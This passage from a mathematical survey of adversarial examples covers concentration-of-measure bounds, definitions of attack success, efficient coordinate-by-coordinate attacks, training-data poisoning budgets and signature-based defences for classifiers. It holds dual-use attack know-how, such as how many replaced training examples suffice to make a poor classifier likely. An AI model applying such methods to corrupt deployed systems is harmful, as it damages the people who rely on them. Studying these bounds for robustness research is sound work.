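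b ≥ √(n·(ln(1/ε) + ln(1/γ))).

The right-hand side is 303.5, so 304 flips are enough. Here both logarithms belong under one root, because the bound comes from a single inequality. The printed version of Theorem 3.7 gives 326 flips, which is more than 304, so it is true in product spaces with k1 = 2 and k2 = 1, but it does not hold for all normal Lévy families.

Talagrand also gives a sharper form of the bound, which replaces the single root by √(n/2)·(√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/γ)). The two forms agree when ε and γ are equal but differ when one is much smaller than the other. To bring all but one input in a million within reach of a 1% error region, the attacker needs 430 flips by the first form and 415 by the second.

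### The exact answer on the cube

The bit strings of length n are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Lawrence Harper gave the exact answer for this space with fair bits in 1966, when he found the sets that grow least. They are the Hamming balls, each consisting of all the strings within a certain number of flips of some centre. Jiang and Yehudayoff (2018), in *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes*, describe Harper's theorem as a discrete analogue of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. For sizes between those of two successive balls, a ball plus part of the next layer, filled in a particular order, grows least. *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (2018) states this for expansions by any number of flips.

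Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) used this to bound a classifier's adversarial risk in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. If a ball, plus part of the next layer if necessary, has probability equal to the risk ε, then the adversarial risk with up to r flips is at least the probability of the same ball with its radius increased by r.

If the ball is centred at the string of all zeros, a string's distance from the centre is its number of ones. For 10,000 fair bits, this number averages 5,000 and has a standard deviation of 50. A classifier that errs on all strings with at most 4,883 ones, and on some of those with 4,884, has a risk of 1%. To cover 99% of the strings, the attacker has to reach this region from strings with about 5,116 ones, which takes 233 flips from one to zero.

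Flipping 233 bits at random would typically change the number of ones by only about 15. The attack works because every flip changes that number in the same direction.

The 233 flips are 2.3% of the bits, or 4.7% of the distance between two random strings. Diochnos and colleagues also show that the sizes of these balls approach a bell curve as n grows, so the required number of flips approaches 4.65 standard deviations of the number of ones, or 2.33·√n. With 40,000 bits, the attacker needs about 465 flips, which is twice as many as with 10,000 bits but half as large a share of the string.

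As in Gaussian space, the gap between 304 and 233 arises because the larger number comes from an exponential bound instead of the true tail. Replacing the exact ball sizes in the theorem of Diochnos and colleagues with a standard exponential estimate, which they also give, raises the result back to about 300 flips.

Harper's theorem covers only fair bits, and for other product spaces Talagrand's bound may be the best available. Talagrand remarks that fair bits are intuitively the worst case for concentration. If so, attackers in other product spaces need roughly no more flips than on the cube. His estimates for unfair bits support this. If each bit equals one with probability p, the leading term of his bound multiplies the fair-bit budget by 2·√(p·(1 − p)) for large n, or 0.6 at p = 0.1.

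All these results require independent coordinates, and the pixels of a photograph are far from independent. If one pixel shows blue sky, its neighbour probably does too. The product-space bounds therefore don't apply directly to photographs, even though a photograph is a list of numbers.

### Other spaces, and training sets

Mahloujifar and colleagues list several normal Lévy families besides the sphere, Gaussian space and product spaces. The list includes the solid cube and the solid ball, both with uniform probability and Euclidean distance, and the rotations of n-dimensional space, with a distance between their matrices. It also includes the orderings of n items, where the distance between two orderings is the number of positions in which they differ. These orderings are not a product space, because an item placed in one position cannot appear in another, so independence is sufficient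 for concentration but not necessary. On the sphere, the bound of Aubrun and colleagues has the same constants as the Gaussian one, k1 = k2 = ½, so with ε = γ = 0.01 the budget is 5.59/√n radians, which is 0.177 radians, or about ten degrees, in 1,000 dimensions.

In the long version of their paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that "natural" spaces are more likely than not to be Lévy families. They offer no count or proof, and the sentence does not appear in the AAAI version. In both versions, they leave the question of whether images form a concentrated space to future work.

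Training examples, by contrast, are usually assumed to be independent, even when they are photographs. The attack on training data from the previous section uses Talagrand's bound, with each example as one coordinate. With 60,000 examples, about 743 correctly labelled replacements, or 1.2% of the training set, are enough to raise the probability of a poor classifier from 1% to 99%. The attacker can make a poor classifier certain with about 372 replacements on average. If the learning algorithm is deterministic and the attacker knows a particular test image in advance, 743 replacements can also raise the probability of an error on that image from 1% to 99%. The pixels within each image can depend on one another in any way, because the Hamming distance counts a replaced example as one change, however different the new image looks.

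## Other definitions of a successful attack, and classifiers without errors

So far, an attack has counted as a success only if the classifier gets the altered input wrong. Many researchers use other criteria, and under some of them even a classifier that never makes a mistake can be attacked successfully.

### Three definitions

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three criteria, which differ in what they compare with h(x′), the classifier's answer to the altered input:

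- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered input.
- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The answer differs from the one the classifier gave for the original input.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the correct label of the original input.

The two-step argument uses the error-region definition. Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition in 2013. The corrupted-instance definition comes from research on damaged inputs, where the classifier must predict the original input's label without seeing that input.

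Suppose an input consists of two bits, with all four combinations equally likely. The correct label is the first bit, but the classifier outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. It is wrong on the input 10 and right on the other three, so its risk is 25%. The attacker may flip one bit.

| Input | Correct label | Classifier's answer | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
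| 00 | 0 | 0 | yes, via 10 | no | no |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | no | yes, via 11 | yes, via 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | yes, already an error | yes, via 11 | yes, already an error |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes, via 10 | yes, via 10 or 01 | yes, via 10 or 01 |

All three definitions give an adversarial risk of 75%, but they differ on which inputs are vulnerable. From 00, the attacker can flip the first bit and reach 10. The classifier still outputs 0, which is now wrong, and only the error-region definition counts this as a success. From 01, flipping the first bit leads to 11, where the classifier correctly outputs 1, but the other two definitions count this as a successful attack. From 10, the attacker can change the classifier's output only by flipping the second bit, which corrects an error, but prediction change still counts this as a successful attack.

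The difference can be much larger for longer inputs. Diochnos and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind on strings of 100 random bits, where the correct label was 1 if every bit on a fixed list was 1. The learning algorithm started with all 100 bits on its own list and dropped a bit whenever that bit was 0 in an example with label 1. When the correct list had 20 or more bits, examples with label 1 were so rare that the algorithm almost always kept all 100. An attacker then has to flip about 50 bits on average to change the classifier's output. With a correct list of 20 bits, about 10 flips are enough to reach an error, because setting those 20 bits to 1 changes the correct label while the classifier still outputs 0.

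The three definitions agree on an input x if the classifier is right about x and the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. In that case h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same label, so comparing h(x′) with any of them gives the same result. If only the first condition holds, prediction change and corrupted instance still agree. Both conditions are plausible for photographs when people supply the correct labels and the changes are too small to see, but we can't assume them in a theorem about every classifier and every ground truth.

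### Expanding a label instead of the errors

The two-step argument gives no bound for a classifier that is always right, because there is no error region to expand. This is a serious objection to calling adversarial examples unavoidable, since the argument does not rule out such a classifier.

Under the prediction-change definition, the argument has a region to expand whenever the classifier uses more than one label. In an appendix, Mahloujifar and colleagues also use the concentration function α to bound attacks of this kind.

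When two labels are equally common, the proof takes only one step. Suppose a classifier labels half of all inputs "cat" and the other half "dog". Expanding the "cat" region by b leaves out at most α(b) of the probability, so at most α(b) of the inputs are "dogs" with no "cat" within b. The same bound holds for "cats" with no "dog" within b. An attacker with budget b can therefore change the label of all but at most 2·α(b) of the inputs. In Gaussian space, a budget of 2.58 standard deviations is enough to change the label of 99% of inputs, whereas reaching an error region of 1% from the same share of inputs takes 4.65. If one label is much rarer than the other, the proof again needs step one to get from the common label to the rare one.

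This proof doesn't use the correct labels, so it also applies to classifiers that have no task. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the isoperimetric inequality for rotations of d-dimensional space to show that various networks with random weights have adversarial examples. These networks are untrained and have no correct answers, so an attack succeeds if it changes the network's output.

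### Images from a smooth generator

Applying the idea to images requires an assumption about how images arise. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator g turns a list z of d independent Gaussian numbers into an image, as many image-generating neural networks do. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change in z causes only a small change in the image. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some constant L.

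Now take any classifier that gives no label to more than half of the images. The share of images whose label changes within distance b is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(b/L)²/2).

At b = 2L, this is 83%. If L = 1 and the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, about √d, then a change of 2L is 20% of that length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

Each z gets the label that the classifier gives to the image g(z), so the labels divide Gaussian space into regions. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most z lie close to some z′ with a different label. Since g is smooth, the image g(z′) is also close to g(z). More labels make the attack easier. If z can move a distance of 1, the exact form of the bound guarantees a new label for 68% of images when there are two equally common labels and for 89% when there are ten.

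The altered image g(z′) is one that the generator can produce. An attacker who may also use other images needs at most the same distance, but Fawzi and colleagues show that a defender can limit this advantage by replacing each incoming image with the nearest one that the generator can produce, and then classifying that. By the triangle inequality, the unrestricted attacker then needs at least half the distance that an attacker restricted to the generator's images needed before the change.

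They also prove that a single change to an image often works against two classifiers. If the two disagree on a share δ of images, and no label is too common, the bound for changing both answers at once is only 2δ lower than the bound for changing one. No similar result holds under the error-region definition. The definitions differ here because the prediction-change definition also counts moves to a genuine member of another class, where two good classifiers will both correctly change their answers.

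Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with real networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, using a generator with d = 100. The bound implies that, for any classifier, a change of at most 10% of an image's typical length can alter the answer on at least a quarter of images. For the most robust network they tested, 0.2% was enough to do this. Part of this fiftyfold gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, because it shrinks to four- to fivefold if one measures changes in z. Even so, the theorem does not rule out classifiers far more robust than those they tested.

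### Classes spread over a cube

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Instead of using a generator, it assumes that each class has a probability density on this cube, and that the density never exceeds some number U. U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube, and must be large for a class that occupies only a small part of it.

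Take any classifier and any class whose label it gives to at most half of the cube's volume. (At most one label can cover more than half.) For a random input from this class, the probability that the classifier is already wrong, or gives a different label to some input within Euclidean distance b, is at least

1 − U·exp(−πb²)/(2πb).

This is an attack under the corrupted-instance definition, because the comparison is with the class from which the original input came.

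The proof expands the region that the classifier does not assign to the class. This region fills at least half of the cube, so expanding it by b leaves out at most exp(−πb²)/(2πb) of the volume. The safe inputs all lie in the part left out, and the density is at most U, so their probability is at most U times the volume of that part. The proof does not require the classifier to make any errors.

The inequality for the cube follows from the Gaussian one. Replacing each coordinate of a Gaussian input with its percentile gives a uniform point in the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. In the terms of Fawzi and colleagues, this map is a smooth generator with L = 1/√(2π).

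Shafahi and colleagues state their theorem with exp(−2πb²), but their own inequality gives exp(−πb²). The stated bound is too strong: when a classifier splits a high-dimensional cube by average brightness and b = 2, more than twice as much of the cube is out of an attack's reach as the bound allows.

With U = 1, a budget of 1 is enough for 99.3% of inputs. This is a small change, since two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart. But U can be enormous. Suppose one class is spread evenly over all dark images, those with values between 0 and 0.5. Its density is 2³⁰⁷², and the bound guarantees nothing unless b exceeds 26. If the other class consists of light images, with values between 0.5 and 1, a classifier can separate the two by average brightness. An attacker would then have to move a typical dark image by almost 14 to change the classifier's answer. What the theorem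 guarantees therefore depends on how spread out image classes are, which can only be determined by measurement.

The choice of distance also matters. Many experiments limit how much an attacker may change any single pixel, and Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is weak in this case. A classifier whose answer depends only on whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5 shows why. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.03 can change its answer on only 6% of uniformly distributed inputs. Talagrand's inequality gives a stronger result for an attacker who may change a few values by any amount. With U = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough for 99% of inputs.

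A classifier that answers "don't know" on most of the cube is still open to attack, because an attacker could push images into the region where it refuses to answer.

### One class at a time

Dohmatob also uses the corrupted-instance definition in his class-by-class theorem. His assumption about μ_k, the distribution of inputs in class k, is that for every other distribution ν,

W(ν, μ_k) ≤ σ·√(2·D(ν‖μ_k)).

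W is the transport distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. D is the relative entropy, which measures how strongly ν differs from μ_k. For a Gaussian class with independent coordinates, σ is the standard deviation of one coordinate.

Let B be the set of inputs to which the classifier gives a label other than k, and let e be its probability within the class. Let S be the set of inputs in the class that are further than b from B, with probability s. Restricting a distribution to a set of probability p gives a relative entropy of ln(1/p). By the assumption, turning the part of μ_k on B into the whole of μ_k therefore takes a distance of at most σ·√(2·ln(1/e)), and turning the whole into the part on S takes at most σ·√(2·ln(1/s)). But every point of S is more than b from every point of B, so the two distances must add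 up to at least b:

b ≤ σ·√(2·ln(1/e)) + σ·√(2·ln(1/s)).

If b₀ is the term that depends on e, then for any budget b above b₀, the share of safe inputs is at most exp(−(b − b₀)²/(2σ²)). This result, Marton's blow-up lemma, applies directly to small sets, and the budget is again a sum of two square roots. For a Gaussian class with σ = 1 and both shares at 1%, the lemma gives a budget of 6.07, compared with the exact value of 4.65.

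The objection about perfect classifiers still applies to Dohmatob's theorem, because b₀ is infinite when e is zero. In the main version of the theorem, however, the attacker moves only among inputs that can occur in class k. If the classes do not overlap, the altered input still belongs to class k, so a wrong answer on it is a real error.

Two of the printed formulas need correction. One is the theorem's bound on the average distance to B, σ·(√ln(1/e) + √(π/2)), which omits the factor of 2 that the introduction includes inside the first root. Without this factor, the bound is false for very accurate classifiers. If B is a half-space with a probability of one in a billion, the formula gives 5.81σ, while the true average is 6.00σ.

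The other mistake is more serious. For attackers who may change every feature by a limited amount, Dohmatob divides the budget by the square root of the number of features. Consider a Gaussian class with 10,000 features and a classifier that errs only when the first feature is below −2.326. If the attacker may change each feature by 0.1, the formula gives a share of safe inputs below one in a billion. The true share is 98.7%, because changing the other 9,999 features does not affect the classifier's output. Dohmatob's experiment on handwritten digits used this kind of attacker. The network's accuracy fell slowly and then steeply, as the formula predicts, but this is weak evidence for concentration because the formula does not follow from concentration.

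### Vulnerable without being wrong

The proofs that cover perfect classifiers count an attack as successful even when the classifier's new answer is correct. Suppose that inputs are Gaussian, that the correct label depends on whether the coordinates add up to more than zero, and that the classifier is always right. An attacker with a budget of 2.58 can change the classifier's answer on 99% of inputs, but the correct label changes too, so the new answer is right and keeping the old one would be a mistake.

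This is less obvious in an example from Tsipras and colleagues that Dohmatob discusses. The label is +1 or −1, with equal probability. One feature matches the label 70% of the time. Each of 10,000 other features is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label. The Gaussian features are of little use individually, but their average gives the right label 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts each of them by 0.06 against the label, the same classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99.87% accuracy without the attack is right at most about 0.3% of the time under it. A classifier that relies only on the first feature is safe from the attack but is right only 70% of the time.

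Under the corrupted-instance definition, this is a conflict between accuracy and robustness. But after the shift, the 10,000 features have exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class, so anyone who saw only the altered input would be right to guess the opposite label. If the ground truth is the most probable label for each input, the attack has moved the input into another class without causing an error.

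The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues also implies that the true classes must lie close together when their densities are low, that is, when each class is spread out. If the classes were more than 2b apart, a classifier could withstand every attack with budget b by assigning each input to the nearest class, which the theorem rules out at such densities. Such closeness seems implausible for photographs, because people do not see a cat turn into a dog after a tiny change.

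Fawzi and colleagues accept a similar consequence of their own theorem, which applies to every way of labelling images, including human judgement. If small changes do not fool people, a smooth generator with very many dimensions cannot be an accurate model of natural images. A generator with 100 dimensions does not yet lead to a contradiction, because the theorem's bound on the size of the change needed is still fairly large. The theorem may therefore be more useful for ruling out models of images than for judging whether every classifier is weak.

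The prediction-change definition suits measuring how stable a classifier's answers are, and it needs no correct labels. It should not be the only measure of quality, because a program that labels every image a panda is perfectly stable. The corrupted-instance definition is appropriate when the altered input is only a damaged copy of the original that matters. For example, a self-driving car has to obey the original road sign under the graffiti. Showing that an attacker can make a classifier give a wrong answer about the altered input itself requires the error-region definition, and therefore a classifier that makes some errors.

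In experiments, the correct label of an altered image is usually unknown, because datasets have labels only for the originals. Researchers can use the original label instead if the change is too small to affect the correct label. With larger changes, they risk counting correct answers as successful attacks.

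## Can the attacker find the nearby error?

The two-step argument shows that a nearby error exists, but an attacker also has to find it. In the earlier example, the inputs are strings of 10,000 fair bits, and the classifier errs on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. At least 99% of strings have an error within 233 flips, but about 10⁴⁷⁹ strings lie within 233 flips of any given string, far too many to check one by one.

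Random guessing almost always fails too. Suppose the attacker doesn't know what the errors have in common and flips 233 randomly chosen bits of a string with 5,000 ones. The result is an error only if at least 175 of the flipped bits were ones, which has a chance of less than one in 10¹⁴. If the string has 5,116 ones, all 233 bits have to be ones, and the chance is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

Random flips mostly cancel out, so an attacker who relies on them would have to flip a sizeable share of all n bits to match the effect of about √n well-chosen flips.

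### Testing inputs beyond the budget

Choosing the guesses more cleverly does not help. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) considered error regions defined by a pattern of n bits that the attacker does not know. A string is an error if it agrees with the pattern in at most half of the positions, so half of all strings are errors. The attacker can ask whether any particular string is an error.

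Suppose the attacker must choose every string to test before getting any answers. The number of strings may grow only polynomially with n (no faster than some fixed power of n), and each must be within a distance of, say, n^0.9 from the input. Etesami and colleagues proved that, when n is large, there are patterns for which such an attacker does no better, by any fixed margin, than leaving the input alone, which already succeeds half of the time.

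An attacker who tests only strings within the budget also gains nothing by choosing each test based on earlier answers. Such an attacker can stop at the first error, so every answer before that is "not an error", and the attacker could have written down the whole list of tests at the start. An efficient attacker therefore has to test strings further away than the budget allows, although the final altered input must lie within it. These distant tests reveal which choices make errors more common.

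### Steering one coordinate at a time

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave the first efficient attack of this kind. They introduced computational concentration of measure, the property that an efficient algorithm can move most points of a space to a nearby point of any sufficiently large set. The algorithm can sample from the distribution and test whether a point belongs to the set, but it gets no description of the set. They proved that every product space has this property under Hamming distance.

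The attack goes through the coordinates once, from first to last. Let p_i be the probability that the altered input would end up an error if the attacker fixed its first i coordinates and the rest were drawn at random. Before any coordinate is fixed, this probability is the risk, so p_0 = ε. Once all n are fixed, p_n is 1 if the altered input is an error and 0 otherwise. The attacker tries to raise the probability from ε to 1 while changing few coordinates.

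At each coordinate, the attacker finds the value that maximizes p. The attacker uses that value if it raises p by at least a fixed step λ, or if the input's own value would lower p by at least λ. Otherwise the coordinate stays as it is.

When the attacker leaves a coordinate unchanged, p moves by less than λ, and these moves don't lower p on average. Over n coordinates they typically add up to about λ·√n. If this is well below ε, they are unlikely to reduce p to zero. Each change the attacker makes raises p by at least λ, and p cannot exceed 1, so the attacker makes about 1/λ changes. If λ is a little below ε/√n, that is on the order of √n/ε changes.

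The idea comes from coin-tossing protocols in cryptography, in which n parties each send a message and the messages together determine a random bit. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz had shown how an attacker who corrupts about √n parties can make the bit's value almost certain. Their general attack takes exponential time and does not always let the attacker choose that value, so Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had to redesign it.

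Their theorem gives an average budget of

(2/ε)·√(n·ln(2/γ)),

where γ is again the share of inputs that the attacker can afford to miss. At ε = γ = 1%, this is about 460·√n, which is more than n until n reaches about 212,000. For strings of 10,000 bits, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing, since anyone can reach an error by changing all the bits. The proven running time grows like n¹², which is polynomial but useless in practice. More generally, the budget grows in proportion to n, or faster, once the risk falls to about 1/√n, whereas the existence theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues still gives a small budget at far lower risks.

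### Ratios instead of differences

The factor 1/ε arises because the attack treats all changes in p of the same size alike. A fall of one percentage point hardly matters when p is 50%, but it is fatal when p is 1%. Etesami and colleagues therefore compare ratios. For each coordinate i, their attacker finds the best value as before and then follows this rule:

1. If the best value would multiply p by at least e^λ, use it.
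2. Otherwise, if the input's own value would multiply p by e^(−λ) or less, use the best value instead.
3. Otherwise, keep the input's own value.

With n = 10,000 and a risk of 1%, a suitable λ is 0.030, so the attacker acts when p would rise or fall by about 3% of its current value. In the example where errors have few ones, setting the first bit to zero raises p by only 2.7%, from 1% to 1.027%, so the attacker leaves that bit unchanged. If many ones then appear early in the string and p falls to about 0.27%, one more zero raises p by 3.1% of its value, and the attacker starts setting bits to zero. The attacker need not know that errors have few ones, because it can use the estimates of p to find which value of each bit raises p.

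The proof tracks ln p. Suppose for now that the attacker can compute p exactly. Under the rule, p never reaches zero, so it always ends at 1, and ln p rises by exactly ln(1/ε) in total.

If case 1 does not apply, no value of the coordinate can multiply p by more than e^λ. Imagine that any value that would cut p by more than a factor of e^λ cuts it by exactly that factor. The average of p over the random values is then at least what p was before. The average of ln p can still fall, because a loss of 3% lowers the logarithm by more than a gain of 3% raises it. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits this fall to λ²/2. Replacing a bad value under case 2 then recovers at least λ, and each change under case 1 also gains at least λ. Adding up all n coordinates gives

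λ·(average number of changes) − n·λ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

The best choice is λ = √(2·ln(1/ε)/n), for which the average number of changes is at most √(2n·ln(1/ε)). For 10,000 bits and a risk of 1%, this bound is 303. That is twice the corresponding bound on the average distance to an error, which is about 152.

Etesami and colleagues also bound the number of changes for nearly every input, not only on average. The probability that the attacker needs k or more changes is at most exp(n·λ² − k·λ)/ε. With λ = k/(2n), this is at most γ once

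k ≥ 2·√(n·ln(1/(εγ))).

For 10,000 bits and ε = γ = 1%, this is 607 changes, again twice as many as the 304 from Talagrand's bound. (When Etesami and colleagues set the parameters for this case, they multiply two logarithms where their theorem and the bound above require a sum.)

The attacker can therefore find an error as close, up to constant factors, as the one the existence theorem for product spaces guarantees. The bound on the distance now depends on the risk through the square root of a logarithm instead of through 1/ε.

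### Estimating the probability

A real attacker cannot compute p exactly but can estimate it. For a given beginning of the input, the attacker draws many random completions, tests each one, and uses the fraction that are errors as the estimate. To find a good value for the next coordinate, the attacker samples many candidate values and estimates p for each.

This works as long as p is not too small. If p is one in a trillion, the attacker would need about a trillion completions to see a single error. Etesami and colleagues therefore let the attacker give up on an input when p falls below a cutoff, and they show that this is rare. Each kept coordinate lowers ln p by at most λ, and by at most about λ²/2 on average. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of small random steps can stray from its expected path, then makes a large total drop in ln p unlikely.

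The running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/γ. If the risk and the miss rate are no smaller than some fixed inverse power of n, such as 1/n², the attack takes time polynomial in n. An exponentially small risk would make it exponentially slow, even though nearby errors may still exist. This is a real restriction on an attacker who can only test inputs and may never see an error if errors are rare enough.

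The attack runs in polynomial time but can still be very slow. With 10,000 bits and ε = γ = 1%, the proof's parameters set the cutoff for p at about 8 × 10⁻¹² and require each estimate of p to have a relative error of at most about 4 × 10⁻¹². Ordinary sampling would need more than 10²⁴ completions for one such estimate, even when p is 1%. Cruder estimates might work well enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover them. The theorem shows that, on a product space, the attack can take exponential time only if the classifier's risk is extremely small.

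### What the attacker has to know

The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier's internal design, its training data or its confidence in each label. But to test whether an input is an error, the attacker must compare the classifier's label h(x) with the correct label c(x), and must do this for a huge number of random completions. The classifier's label may be easy to get, but the correct label is harder because, for photographs, it usually comes from a person.

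An attacker who only wants to change the classifier's answer does not need the correct label. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that their method also works under the prediction-change definition, even when the attacker picks the new label in advance. Each test then takes only one query to the classifier.

Correct labels are also less of an obstacle in attacks on training data. Each coordinate is now a training example, and the attacker tests a completed training set by running the learning algorithm on it and checking the resulting classifier. With 60,000 examples, about 1,487 correctly labelled replacements are enough to raise the probability of a poor classifier from 1% to 99%. This is twice the 743 given by Talagrand's bound. Unlike in the earlier attack, the attacker decides about each example without seeing the later ones, so the attack can run while data is still arriving. Every test requires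 training a classifier from scratch, so the attack is efficient only if the learning algorithm is.

### Dependent coordinates and other distances

Etesami and colleagues also prove their theorem for sequences in which each coordinate may depend on the earlier ones. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other, but this version of the theorem does not cover small changes to a given input. Its attacker has an extra power, because the coordinates after a change are drawn afresh to fit the altered beginning. This suits a coin-tossing protocol, where later parties respond to the messages they have seen. In a photograph, all the pixels are already fixed. If the attacker changes one and redraws the later ones to match, the result may be a completely different picture, even though this counts as only one change in the theorem.

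For Gaussian inputs, the result depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the algorithm finds an error within order √(n·ln(1/(εγ))) of most inputs. For comparison, the absolute values of a typical input's coordinates add up to about 0.8·n. The proof represents each Gaussian number by a block of n bits. The number of ones in each block nearly follows a bell curve, so the attacker can convert an input into n² bits, run the algorithm on them and convert the result back. Each flipped bit changes a Gaussian number by only about 1/√n.

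For Euclidean distance, the algorithm is much further from the best possible. Changing about √n coordinates, each by a moderate amount, moves the input by about n^(1/4), whereas the nearest error lies within a distance that doesn't grow with n. At n = 150,528 and ε = γ = 1%, the worst-case budget is 2,355 changed coordinates. If each moved by one standard deviation, the Euclidean distance would be about 49, roughly ten times the 4.65 that the isoperimetric inequality guarantees. Relative to the input's length, the distance the algorithm moves an input still shrinks as n grows, but only like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. Etesami and colleagues obtain the same rate on the sphere. In these spaces, an efficient attacker who only tests inputs may therefore be weaker than the existence theorem suggests, although a better algorithm might close the gap.

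### Signed inputs

Cryptographers often accept that an attack exists as long as nobody can carry it out. For example, a short key can protect a long message from everyone except someone with unlimited computing power. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) showed that the same approach can protect a classifier.

They used digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, producing a valid signature for a new message is thought to be computationally infeasible.

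A classifier may err on only 1% of inputs but have an error within a few changes of 99% of them. Garg and colleagues build a new task from such a classifier by attaching to every input x a short signature of x and the public key for checking it. Each input gets its own fresh pair of keys. The new classifier checks the signature, refuses to answer if it is invalid, and otherwise gives the same label as the old classifier. An attack succeeds only if the new classifier gives a wrong label, so causing a refusal doesn't count.

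An attacker who changes x now needs a valid signature for the altered version. Forging one is infeasible, but the attacker could try to replace the public key with one whose private key they know. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the public key in an error-correcting code, which spreads it over so many bits that replacing it would exceed the budget. An efficient attacker therefore succeeds on hardly more than the original 1% of inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one works. Because the signature is short, replacing it adds few changes, and this attacker still succeeds on about 99% of inputs.

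Refusing to answer is not always acceptable, for instance when a car has to react to a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues give a second construction in which the classifier always returns one of two labels. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, while attackers with unlimited computing power can raise its error rate to about one half, the rate of random guessing.

They also prove a converse. Suppose a classifier is clearly safer from efficient attackers than from unlimited ones, on a distribution that can be sampled efficiently. Then one can efficiently generate logical puzzles that almost always have solutions but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. So this kind of protection is possible only if the assumption of computational hardness holds, and nobody has proved that it does.

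### Why the results are compatible

The algorithm of Etesami and colleagues works on product spaces, but signed inputs do not form a product space because the signature depends on both x and the key. The version for dependent coordinates does not break the scheme either. If the key comes last, redrawing the later coordinates after a change to x replaces the key, which changes far more bits than the budget allows. If the key comes first, drawing a signature that fits the altered x amounts to forging one, so the attacker cannot generate the random completions the algorithm requires.

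Requiring signatures is not enough to protect a classifier on a product space either. If all the bits are independent, almost no random input has a valid signature, so the classifier refuses almost all of them. Wrongly labelled inputs with valid signatures are also too rare for the algorithm to find efficiently, since otherwise a forger could succeed by guessing. If refusals count as errors, the risk is already close to 100%, so the attacker hardly needs an algorithm.

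Neither result applies to photographs. Their pixels are not independent, so the polynomial-time attack does not carry over, and they don't come with signatures. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect practical tasks such as image classification. Attackers of trained networks also often have more information than yes-or-no tests provide. Some can see the probability the network assigns to each label, and those who know its internal design can calculate which small changes raise the chance of an error.

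## Experiments where the distribution is known: spheres and noisy images

The theorem limits how far errors can lie from most inputs, but a trained network's errors might lie much closer than that limit. Concentration would then explain only part of the network's weakness. Comparing the two distances requires a distribution for which the limit can be calculated and an attack that finds nearby errors. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for points on two spheres in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, which first appeared as *Adversarial Spheres*.

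### Telling two spheres apart

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. It lies in a random direction from the origin, at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 with equal probability, and the classifier must identify which. A classifier that checks whether the distance exceeds 1.15 makes no errors. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out that the best classifier also withstands every change of up to 0.15, half of the gap between the spheres. The task itself therefore doesn't force a classifier to be vulnerable to small changes.

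Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on 50 million points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors.

An attack using projected gradient descent did find errors. It moved the input in many small steps, each chosen to make the network's answer worse, and rescaled the point to its original distance from the origin after every step. This kept the correct label the same, so any wrong answer was a real error under the error-region definition.

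The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, although some may still have existed.

Some errors on this task may come from the networks' design. Other researchers had noticed that a trained network could misclassify all its training points after they moved each point straight in or out to the other sphere. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, explained this for idealized, infinitely wide networks. Moving a point this way multiplies the network's output by the ratio of the two radii and adds a term that depends on the output bias, a constant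 in the last layer. If the bias is small, the output keeps its sign, so the network gives the same answer even though the correct label has changed. A larger bias removed the effect.

These networks relied mainly on a point's direction, although only its length mattered. Bachmann and colleagues therefore doubt that the finding is very informative about more realistic data, where direction does matter.

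### Errors that cancel out

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares its hidden values. Its answer depends only on whether

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

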